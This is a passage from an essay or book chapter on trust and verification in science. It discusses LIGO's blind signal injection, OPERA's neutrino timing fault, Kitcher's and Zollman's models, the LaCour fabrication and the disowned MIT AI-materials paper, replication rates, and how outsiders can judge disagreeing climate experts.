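Miller and Freiman describe several answers. Alexander Bird thinks the whole scientific community can know things, because its members depend on one another's theories, instruments and software much as the organs of a body depend on one another. K. Brad Wray thinks only smaller research teams are connected closely enough for that. Karin Knorr Cetina, who studied physicists at CERN, concluded that they trust "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and procedures together. Ronald Giere objected that an experiment has no consciousness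 or intentions. In his view, people and machines can share the work of producing knowledge without forming a separate entity that knows things.

Giere is right that the charm experiment has no mind, but this does not settle Hardwig's puzzle about whether D or E knows the result. Torsten Wilholt's suggestion is more useful to E. He thinks a group can deserve trust without having a mind, because its members follow shared conventions about how much evidence a claim needs. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if background events alone would produce such a strong signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries. E can learn about this convention, and how well it has worked, without knowing anything about the 99 authors.

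### Character, trust and reliance

Conventions help only if people follow them. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that scientific knowledge therefore depends on researchers' character. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig thought a trustworthy colleague must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. He counted even competence as partly a matter of character, because keeping up with a field takes self-discipline.

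The main alternative is that scientists can rely on one another's self-interest. Michel Blais compared research to a repeated game in which players reward colleagues who report truthfully and stop cooperating with those who do not. If cheating ruins careers, even a selfish physicist has reason to be honest. Hardwig replied that institutions often fail to punish cheats, and that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Karen Frost-Arnold added that reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued but do not audit every stage of the work. She also pointed out that a graduate student can hardly retaliate against a professor, and warned that close monitoring may backfire because people who feel distrusted may stop trying to deserve trust.

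In practice, scientists seem to combine these approaches. Rolin describes Susann Wagenknecht's study of research groups, whose members rarely relied on personal trust alone when deciding whether to believe a colleague. They asked questions, watched how well the colleague answered and checked whether the claim fitted what they already knew. D may be unable to repeat A's camera test, but can ask why A chose a particular lens and notice if the answer makes no sense.

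In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) challenges an assumption that Hardwig and most of his critics share, that scientists have to trust one another at all. For Machery, trusting colleagues means assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, while relying on them means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters without trusting them to hit the ball, because even Ty Cobb, one of the greatest, succeeded in only about 37% of his attempts. A lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next opportunity. Machery accepts that most scientists do trust their collaborators, but he thinks they could stop, and he advises them to "Rely on, and verify".

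A baseball manager can rely on unreliable hitters because a team can win even though most attempts fail. In Hardwig's chain, however, everyone has to be right, and three people with Cobb's success rate would all succeed only about 5% of the time. Machery does not suggest that scientists are this unreliable. But he says that relying on people justifies believing only that what they say *might* be true, and if D believes only that m and n might be true, D can conclude only that p might be. Machery is therefore right that a team can begin its work without trust, but most of the confidence in the result then has to come from verification. D still has to believe the checker, but a false result will survive only if both A and the checker go wrong.

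### Separate detectors and hidden answers

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN smashes protons together inside several detectors. Two of them, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same kinds of new particles but have different designs and separate teams of about 3,000 people each. In July 2012 both teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. ATLAS put its mass at 126.0 gigaelectronvolts and CMS at 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. No member of ATLAS could have checked everything ATLAS did, but a serious mistake in its magnets, software or arithmetic would probably have made its result disagree with CMS's. The two results are not fully independent, because the teams share the collider and much of the theory they use to interpret the data.

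The teams also try to prevent wishful thinking. Physicists who can see the answer while choosing their methods may stop looking for mistakes once it looks right. In a *blinded analysis*, they fix their methods before they see the answer. Before the Higgs announcement, CMS analysts settled their rules for selecting the 2012 data without looking at the data in the mass range where the particle might appear.

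Two detectors can agree by chance. In December 2015 both teams reported slightly too many pairs of photons with a combined mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the new particle might be, but by August 2016 the teams had collected much more data and the excess had disappeared. Neither team had claimed a discovery, since neither signal came close to the usual standard. The teams were looking at so many possible masses and kinds of event that some coincidences were likely.

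### The signal in the envelope

The physicists of LIGO went further and tested themselves with a fake discovery. LIGO is a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana that look for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO's members and their partners at Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data. These colleagues would write down what they had done, even if they had added nothing, and seal it in an envelope until the analysis was complete.

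On 16 September 2010 LIGO's detectors picked up a fake signal, and the scientists who studied it did not learn that it was fake for six months. It had the rising "chirp" that two black holes or neutron stars should produce as they merge. According to LIGO's account, astronomers pointed telescopes at the part of the sky the signal seemed to come from. Analysts calculated that noise would imitate it only about once in 7,000 years, and they could think of no fault that would affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart at the same moment. A separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce a discovery. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video, somebody opened the envelope that revealed the fake.

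The figure of 7,000 years had ruled out noise fairly convincingly, but it could not distinguish a real signal from a good imitation, because the likelihood ratio between the two was about 1. A later talk by LIGO (2017) describes how some members were tempted to imagine a Nobel Prize and others to dismiss the signal and get some sleep. This uncertainty was useful because it gave both groups a reason to doubt their first reaction.

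The team had correctly identified a merger but had got two details wrong. They thought two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, whereas the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. The people who made the fake signal had caused these mistakes by using old software with an outdated model of the waves and a wrong sign in the signal for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for this, they recovered the right values.

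The exercise mainly showed that LIGO would recognise a real signal of a familiar kind. It was weaker evidence of how often an unknown fault might produce a false one. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave, in September 2015, the people in charge of fake signals told their colleagues that they had not planted it, and most of the team still had to take their word for that.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

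In September 2011 OPERA, a team of about 170 physicists with a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 km away, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Almost nobody believed the result. Light takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds to cover this distance, so the neutrinos would have been faster by about one part in 40,000. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the team had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos, had spent months looking for a mistake, and was inviting other physicists to look for one.

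There was already strong evidence against the result. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star about 160,000 light-years away reached the Earth a few hours before its light. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so it was still possible that only very energetic neutrinos travelled faster than light.

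OPERA's result also depended on auxiliary assumptions about distance and time. The distance would have had to be wrong by 18 metres to explain the discrepancy, but surveyors had measured it to within 20 centimetres. In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, in case the long pulses had confused the timing, and got the same answer. This ruled out that mistake, but both measurements used the same clock system, so they were not independent tests of whether that system was accurate.

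In December the team began to re-measure how long a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface took to reach the detector's main clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. In 2006 it had taken 40,995.5 nanoseconds. In the final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) report a new figure of 41,068.6, about 73 nanoseconds more. Someone had not connected an optical cable properly, so less light was getting through and the electronics took longer to respond. The main clock was therefore about 73 nanoseconds behind and recorded each neutrino's arrival too early. When technicians reconnected the cable, the delay returned to 40,994.1. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly too fast, had partly hidden the first. With both corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light, with uncertainties of about 7 from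 chance and 8 from the equipment, so there was no longer any sign that they were faster.

Another detector in the same laboratory, LVD, made it possible to check whether the cable had been loose while OPERA was timing the neutrinos. Now and then a muon, a particle produced by cosmic rays, comes in almost horizontally where the mountain is thinner, passes through OPERA and reaches LVD about 160 metres further on. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) uses 306 such muons, recorded over five years. The measured time between the two detectors should have stayed the same, but it jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and dropped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore been present throughout the neutrino measurements. This check did not require knowing the distance to CERN, as the full title of *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) states.

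In March 2012 the team running ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos had arrived no sooner than light would have. The original measurement used 15,000 neutrinos, but a larger sample does not correct the error from a faulty clock. By June, at least five teams had contradicted the original result, according to Physics Today's *Last word on faster-than-light neutrinos* (2012).

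OPERA's mistake is a good test of Hardwig's ideas. Whoever measured the fibre delay in 2006 was in A's position and gave an honest, careful report that was correct at the time. The report became false two years later, and the colleagues who relied on it had no reason to suspect A. Good character therefore does not protect a team from relying on an outdated measurement. A conscientious team would repeat the measurement from time to time, but nobody can keep re-measuring everything.

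The muons also create a difficulty for group knowledge. By September 2011 OPERA and LVD had three years of data that, taken together, showed a fault in OPERA's timing. If a group knew whatever its members' combined evidence supported, the two teams would have known about the fault while OPERA was announcing its result. But nobody had compared the data to look for a fault, so it would be odd to say that they knew. Defenders of group knowledge can reasonably answer that somebody has to combine the evidence, as D does in Hardwig's chain. The group's knowledge then depends heavily on what particular members have noticed.

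### How many people should try each method?

Other teams could correct OPERA quickly because they already had different equipment running. A community that uses only one method lacks this protection, and everyone fails if the method is wrong for the problem. But researchers who each choose the method they think most likely to succeed may all choose the same one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community could avoid this.

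Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them, and they are still working on the problem. One of his historical examples is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s when most geologists thought physics had ruled it out. Even if du Toit was unreasonable on the evidence he had, geology was better off because somebody was still working on the idea.

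Kitcher described each method by a formula for its chance of success when n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on it, rises as people join, and approaches a ceiling. His own formulas are more complicated, but a simple pair illustrates the model. Suppose there are ten researchers, and the chance of success is 0.6n/(n + 2) for method 1 and 0.3n/(n + 2) for method 2. Suppose also, as Kitcher does, that at most one of the methods can work, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of the two chances.

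If all ten use method 1, their chance of solving the problem is 6/12, or 0.50. If four of them switch to method 2, the chance rises to 0.45 + 0.20, or 0.65. The tenth person on method 1 adds less than 0.01 to the total, while the first person on method 2 adds 0.10.

A ruler who cared only about the answer would therefore order a 6–4 split. Kitcher's more surprising point is that selfish researchers can get close to this without any orders. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it:

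| People on methods 1 and 2 | Chance that the group succeeds | Each person's chance on method 1 | Each person's chance on method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.591 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.630 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.647 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.650 | 0.075 | 0.050 |

When all ten are on method 1, anyone who leaves doubles their chance of the prize, from 0.05 to 0.10. A second person also gains by leaving. At 8–2, a third would gain nothing, since their chance is 0.060 either way, so people stop there. The 7–3 split is stable for the same reason, but at 6–4 someone on method 2 would do better by going back to method 1. Competing for the prize therefore leads researchers to split 8–2 or 7–3, which gives the group a 0.63 or about 0.65 chance of success, compared with 0.50 if all ten choose the more promising method.

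Dividing the group can still be best when both methods could work. If they succeed or fail independently, the best split is 7–3, though the group's chance of success is then only about 0.56. A more serious complication is that some methods make no progress until several people work on them. A person who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so the whole community can get stuck on method 1. Kitcher's remedy was for the head of a laboratory to move a whole team at once.

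Kitcher's model also assumes that researchers know how many colleagues are using each method and agree about the chances of success. University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened these two main assumptions and found that the model behaved quite differently. In the example above, suppose all ten researchers are using method 1, but each wrongly believes that three others are already trying method 2. None of them sees any advantage in switching, so the group's chance of success stays at 0.50. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that the spread of researchers depends on institutions as well as individual ambition. For example, a funding body can pay for the neglected method directly.

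In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) proposed a different model, in which researchers explore an unknown landscape whose hills stand for important results. They found that mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, make followers more productive, so a mixture of the two is ideal for many fields. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in the argument. They showed that deliberately looking for new approaches is not always the best strategy, and concluded that the model gave no reason to divide the work at all. Their criticism does not undermine the general case for trying more than one method, but none of these models determines how many people in a real community should try each.

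Kitcher's researchers know the odds from the start. In papers published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to learn the odds from one another's results. In his model, they choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better, share their results with the colleagues they are in touch with, and revise their beliefs using Bayes's theorem. Zollman found that when everyone immediately heard all the results, groups settled on an answer sooner than when each person heard only from a few neighbours, but they were wrong more often.

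An unlucky early result can end research on a good idea. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%. If the first team treats ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment will cure four or fewer, which would make it look worse than the old one. If everyone hears this at once and goes back to the old treatment, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If a second team has not heard and runs its own trial of ten, the chance that both trials look this bad is under 3%. Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit, because people who begin with strong opinions keep testing a treatment after others would have given up. But too much isolation and stubbornness together can stop a group from agreeing for a very long time.

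Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later ran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings. They found that sharing less helped noticeably only when the problem was hard, meaning that the community was small, each experiment produced little data and the better option was only slightly better. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner.

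Zollman's main historical example fits the model only loosely. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Palmer's result discouraged others, as in the model, but his sample was too large for bad luck alone to explain it. He had probably used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and a second team using it would probably have missed them too. Warren saw them clearly with a silver stain.

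## A fabricated study of persuasion: how much a published result is worth

OPERA's mistake was an honest one, and other teams could time neutrinos with their own equipment. Readers of a survey are worse off if only one person has ever seen the answers. In December 2014 Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, an eminent political scientist at Columbia University, published a survey study in the journal *Science*. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) described sending 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers to talk to voters on their doorsteps about same-sex marriage. It said the voters also answered a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. It reported that both kinds of canvasser changed minds at first, but only the gay canvassers' effect lasted.

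The effect was also very large. Healy recalls in *Fake Science, Real Consequences* (2015) that the statistician Andrew Gelman was stunned that opinions had moved by 0.4 on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.8 after nine months. Most attempts at persuasion have small effects that usually fade. When a radio producer described the study to Jon Krosnick, a Stanford psychologist who works on attitude change, he said it did not sound plausible. Then he looked up the paper, saw Green's name on it and stopped doubting, because he trusted Green completely. Green's record made this a reasonable inference, but Green had never seen the original survey responses, so his name on the paper was poor evidence that anyone had filled in a survey.

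### A pilot study that would not work

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to run one like it on prejudice against transgender people. The cost of such a study had puzzled Broockman since 2013. LaCour seemed to have paid about 10,000 people roughly $100 each, or about a million dollars in total, and survey firms told Broockman they could not do the work at a price a student could afford.

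In May 2015 Broockman and Kalla wrote to almost 14,000 voters in Miami, and after a week only about 100 had agreed to take part. LaCour and Green had reported a response rate of 12%. As with the failed predictions Duhem described, the result did not show which assumption was wrong. Miami might be different from Los Angeles, or the letter might have been badly written. The students therefore rang the survey firm they believed LaCour had used to ask about its method. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that the firm had not heard of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and could not have done much of what the paper described.

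They then went back to the data that LaCour had posted online and brought in Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale. They first repeated one of the paper's main calculations and got exactly the published figure, an effect of 6.8 points, which showed that they had the right file. Recalculating a published number from an author's own data gives little evidence that the data are real, since the calculation works equally well on invented answers.

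The surveys had asked people to rate their feelings towards gay men and lesbians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Broockman suspected that the first round of ratings came from an existing national survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, and Kalla found a copy. The share of people with ratings below any given point on the scale never differed between the two datasets by more than 0.9 percentage points. LaCour's voters were supposed to come from Los Angeles County, but their ratings matched those of the national survey's Californians less closely, with a largest gap of 6 points. When the team compared LaCour's data with other surveys, the largest gap was between 17 and 28 points, depending on the survey.

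The later rounds looked like the first round with random numbers added. Three features of the voters whom no canvasser had visited, in the second of the paper's two experiments, show this most clearly:

- People using a feeling thermometer often choose exactly 50. In the first round 231 out of 1,203 did so (19%), but in the second only 34 out of 1,039 did (3%). Adding a random number to each 50 would have this effect.
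- Only one person chose exactly 0 in the first round, but 38 did in the second. This is what happens if some low ratings fall below zero and somebody resets them to zero.
- Each later round resembled the first more closely than it resembled any other later round. The correlation with the first round was 0.972 for the second round and 0.959 for the third. If both were the first round plus unrelated random numbers, their correlation with each other should be about 0.972 × 0.959, or 0.932. It was 0.931. In real data, some of the people who had changed their minds by the second round would still have changed them by the third.

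The voters whom canvassers reached also had the same starting opinions as those they missed, although people who answer the door usually differ from people who do not. Broockman and his colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive. Multiplying a likelihood ratio for each would be wrong, because several of them have the same cause. The researchers' best evidence was that a simple procedure reproduced the patterns. They added random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.4 to the national survey's ratings, cut off the results at 0 and 100, and got ratings that a statistical test could not distinguish from LaCour's third round.

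They found the national survey on 16 May, and three days later Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. The journal did so on 28 May. McNutt explained in the notice, *Editorial retraction* (2015), that LaCour had misdescribed the payments to voters and the study's funding, and added that he had not produced the original data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. He said he had destroyed the data to comply with university policy, but as Bartlett reports in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (2015), the policy only required researchers to destroy information that identified people.

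### Why Green and the referees missed it

Hardwig thought that scientists have to rely on their colleagues' good character, as Green relied on LaCour's. Green lacked his own university's approval to handle data about the participants, so he took care to analyse only the files LaCour had prepared. He also held back out of consideration for LaCour, explaining in a *New York Times* article, reposted as The Aquila Report's *Doubts about study of gay canvassers rattles the field*, that a senior professor who grabs a student's data may seem to be pushing the student aside. He later called his failure to check the original survey records "a serious mistake" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, 2025).

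Green asked Alex Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, to check the analysis, and Coppock found the code clear and well designed. But he too had only the files LaCour had prepared. Bartlett suggests that several senior researchers may each have assumed that another was supervising LaCour closely. The psychologist David Sears signed the application for ethical approval but could not remember doing so.

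The referees had even less evidence. The response rate might have made them suspicious, but the editor of *Science* said that the large payments to voters LaCour reported had convinced them it was real. LaCour's lawyer later admitted that there had been no such payments, only a chance to win an iPad. The referees had checked one of LaCour's statements against another, which can expose a fabrication only if it is inconsistent.

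The canvassing was real. Volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center had gone from door to door, and had talked to some households about recycling to provide a comparison group. They could therefore vouch for the conversations, but only the surveys could measure the effect on voters months later.

Broockman and Kalla found the problem because they needed the result to hold. They had built their budget and sample size around a response rate of 12%, whereas someone who merely cites that figure loses nothing if it is wrong. This kind of check is useful because it does not require anyone to be suspicious, but it is slow and unreliable. Broockman had noticed oddities in the data in December 2014, and friends and advisers mostly told him to keep quiet because they feared he would get a reputation as a troublemaker. If LaCour had not posted his data, Broockman and Kalla might have blamed Miami and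 given up. Broockman himself credits open data for the discovery.

### The real experiment

The Miami study went ahead with a new design. Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 voters to take a survey, and 1,825 (2.7%) did. They assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door, and 385 of them answered the last survey three months later.

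The conversations made voters feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians had warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still present after three months, and both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had produced it.

The evidence that voters became more willing to support a law against discrimination is weaker. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference between the groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in later surveys, and a difference then appeared. The difference was 0.36 on a scale from −3 to +3. By three months it was 0.30, which was significant only on the more lenient one-sided version of the usual test.

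In Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Broockman and Kalla point out that the retraction had left LaCour's hypothesis unproven, not disproved. Their experiment supports the general claim that a short conversation can durably reduce prejudice. It does not support the 2014 paper's most distinctive claim, that only members of the group concerned have a lasting effect, but it does not refute that claim either, because the experiment studied a different prejudice. Anyone who came to believe the general claim in 2014 because of LaCour therefore had a belief that may well have been true but was not knowledge, as Wilma did when Fred made up his story about Barney.

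This time a Berkeley professor, Gabriel Lenz, independently confirmed that Broockman and Kalla had collected their data. By 2025 they had repeated the experiment in various forms nine or ten times, on immigration as well as transgender people. These repetitions protect well against a chance result, but less well against a mistake in the method, because the same people designed them.

### A study that nobody could repeat

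In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper online that no journal had yet reviewed. He claimed that when an unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who were looking for new materials, they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in *The Wall Street Journal*. The law firm McGuireWoods used the paper in a note to its clients, *MIT Study Aligns With USPTO’s Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), to suggest that patent applications might soon increase sharply. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also cited it in publications, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

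On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT said that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from publishing the outcome of its inquiry, so outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their own concerns, joined in the statement. MIT had begun the confidential inquiry in early February. When the Congressional Research Service published its report on 27 March and the European Central Bank on 1 April, their staff could not have known that the economists who had praised the paper now doubted it.

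Nobody could expose this study the way Broockman and Kalla had exposed LaCour's, because the company was anonymous and couldn't be contacted, and few employers could run a trial on a thousand scientists. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised the alarm in January 2025. He asked Acemoglu and Autor how the AI tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it.

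The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, lists other warning signs. Very few American companies employ so many people to discover materials of such different kinds. The paper also measured how new each material was by comparing its atomic positions with those of known materials, and put metals and polymers on a single scale without explaining how. The blogger wrote this after MIT's announcement, when the problems were easier to see, and the conclusion that Toner-Rodgers invented all the data is the blogger's own. But a materials scientist could have objected to the measure of novelty on the day the paper appeared. Its main readers were economists, who could judge the statistics but had to take the chemistry on trust.

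### How often a significant finding is true

Both cases are unusual. To judge an ordinary paper, a reader needs to know how often published findings are true. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. As John Ioannidis explained in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the proportion of significant results that are true depends on this threshold, on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, and on the studies' *power*, which is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, so the proportion need not be 95%.

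Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true, with a power of 0.8. They will get significant results for 240 of the true hypotheses and for 5% of the 700 false ones, which is 35. Of the 275 significant findings, 240 are true, or about 87%. Now suppose that only 100 of the hypotheses are true, because the field prefers surprising ideas, and that small samples reduce the power to 0.5. There will be 50 true findings and 45 false ones, so only about 53% are true. In general, if π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, the proportion of significant findings that are true is

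π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

This is another use of Bayes's theorem. A significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, in the first field and 10 in the second. LaCour and Green's claim contradicted most earlier research on persuasion, so even a reader sure the data were real had reason to place the claim nearer to the second field.

The calculation assumes that researchers are honest and choose their analysis in advance. In surveys that Daniele Fanelli reviewed in 2009, about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. The table shows what would happen if 2% of studies were fabricated and always reported success, which is probably too pessimistic. It also shows the effect of doubling the false-positive rate to 10%, which researchers can easily do without lying, by trying several analyses and reporting the one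 that works.

| Share of significant findings that are true | 30% of hypotheses true, power 0.8 | 10% of hypotheses true, power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest studies, 5% false-positive rate | 87% | 53% |
| The same, but 2% of studies fabricated | 83% | 45% |
| Honest studies, 10% false-positive rate | 77% | 36% |

Flexible analysis does more damage than fraud in both columns. This agrees with Broockman's opinion, ten years after the LaCour case, that fraud would not be among the top five reasons academic research is less truthful than it could be.

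### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

Nobody knows what proportion of tested hypotheses are true, so the formula cannot show which column is more realistic. Repeating a sample of published studies gives some indication. In the best-known attempt, published in 2015, the 270 researchers of the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals of 2008. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors for advice, and chose samples large enough to give an average power of 92% if the effects were as large as first reported. Of the original studies, 97 had significant results, but only 36% of their repetitions did, and the effects were on average half as large. The rate of significant results among the repetitions was 50% in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and attention, and 25%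 in social psychology.

Newer projects have covered more fields. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, reported on biomedical experiments that used common methods with cells and rodents. In 2026 the SCORE project published results for papers across the social and behavioural sciences. Economics had done somewhat better in an earlier, much smaller project led by Colin Camerer.

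| Project | Field | Number repeated | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | Psychology | 97 studies with significant results | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | Experimental economics | 18 studies | 61% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025 | Laboratory biomedicine | 47 experiments | 15–45%, depending on the definition of success |
| SCORE, 2026 | Social and behavioural sciences | 164 papers | 49% |

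These rates are closer to what the pessimistic column implies. If the repetitions had a power of 90%, they should succeed for about 79% of the significant findings in the first field and about 49% in the second. But the success rate can be lower than the proportion of findings that are true, because a true effect that is smaller than first reported is harder to detect, even with a larger sample. If the psychologists' repetitions had a real power of 60% instead of 92%, a success rate of 36% would mean that up to 60% of the original findings were true, since 0.36/0.6 is 0.6.

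A repetition can also fail because the replicators made a mistake. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, show that replicators have the same freedom to choose designs and analyses as the original researchers, and can use it, even unintentionally, to hide a real effect. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues had already complained that some of the 2015 repetitions were unfaithful. One used Italians to repeat a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans. The objection is fair in principle, but unfaithful procedures do not explain most of the failures. In 2020 another large team revised ten of the disputed repetitions with expert advice and ran them again with more participants, and the effects were hardly any larger.

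A single repetition is still very informative. In the pessimistic field, a significant finding has a 53% chance of being true. If an independent team repeats the study with a power of 0.9 and finds a significant effect in the same direction, the chance rises to about 98%. If the team finds no such effect, the chance drops to about 10%.

### Textbook claims

The projects behind the 49% success rate sampled individual findings, most of them new when published, so the rate does not imply that half of what a textbook contains is false. A claim usually gets into a textbook later, after many teams have used it in work that would have failed if it were wrong. In the Many Labs project of 2014, psychologists repeated 13 effects, most of them well known, across 36 laboratory and online samples, and 10 held up clearly.

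But a large number of supporting studies is not always enough. By 2010 researchers had published 198 tests of *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control runs out with use, and together they seemed to show a solid effect. In 2016 a team of 23 laboratories all ran the same test, with more than 2,000 people in total, and found an effect close to zero. Journals prefer positive results, so earlier studies that found nothing were less likely to appear. This biased the whole literature in the same direction, so the published studies were not independent evidence for the effect. The 23 laboratories avoided the problem by agreeing to publish whatever they found.

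Some textbook claims don't need such a project. In 1935 the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop reported that people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Anyone with coloured pens, a watch and a friend can see the effect in five minutes. Lecturers demonstrate it to new students every year, so a great many people would have noticed if it were false.

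## Global warming: how an outsider can judge between experts

Anyone can test the Stroop effect at home, but not whether human emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases are warming the climate. Most people have to rely on experts, who sometimes disagree. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five researchers, including the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer and the physicist Steven Koonin. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate, but they criticised the models scientists use to project warming and suggested that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe. More than 85 other scientists replied with a long review. Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarised it for policymakers in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* and concluded that the five had failed to represent the evidence adequately.

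Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice should do when two people who both claim expertise contradict each other and the novice knows too little about the subject to judge between them. Non-reductionism doesn't help, because a hearer who may believe either speaker by default still cannot believe both. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

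### Judging an argument without following it

Experts support their views mostly with statements Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't personally check whether they are true. The novice also can't tell how strongly these statements support the conclusion. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, although he warns that quick and smooth answers may only reflect practice in debating.

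In a 2025 talk at the University of Texas, Koonin showed a graph of temperatures in the tropical lower stratosphere, which lies just above the layer of air where nearly all weather happens. The graph showed warming of about 0.27 °C per decade, far more than in climate models, and he told the audience that the models had "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how the atmosphere warms. Few listeners could have known that the usual satellite records show a trend within 0.1 °C per decade of zero. RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a mocking post on a blog by climate scientists, reports that a later paper corrected the graph and that Christy, one of Koonin's co-authors on the government report, confirmed that the graph's data were wrong.

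An outsider can understand a concession like Christy's without understanding satellites. But the concession came a year after the talk and concerned one graph that the government report had not included. It does not show that the models are right about everything else.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman's second kind of evidence, the number of experts on each side, can mislead, because copied opinions add nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To say exactly when a second opinion counts, suppose that X already believes a hypothesis H, and that Y now turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

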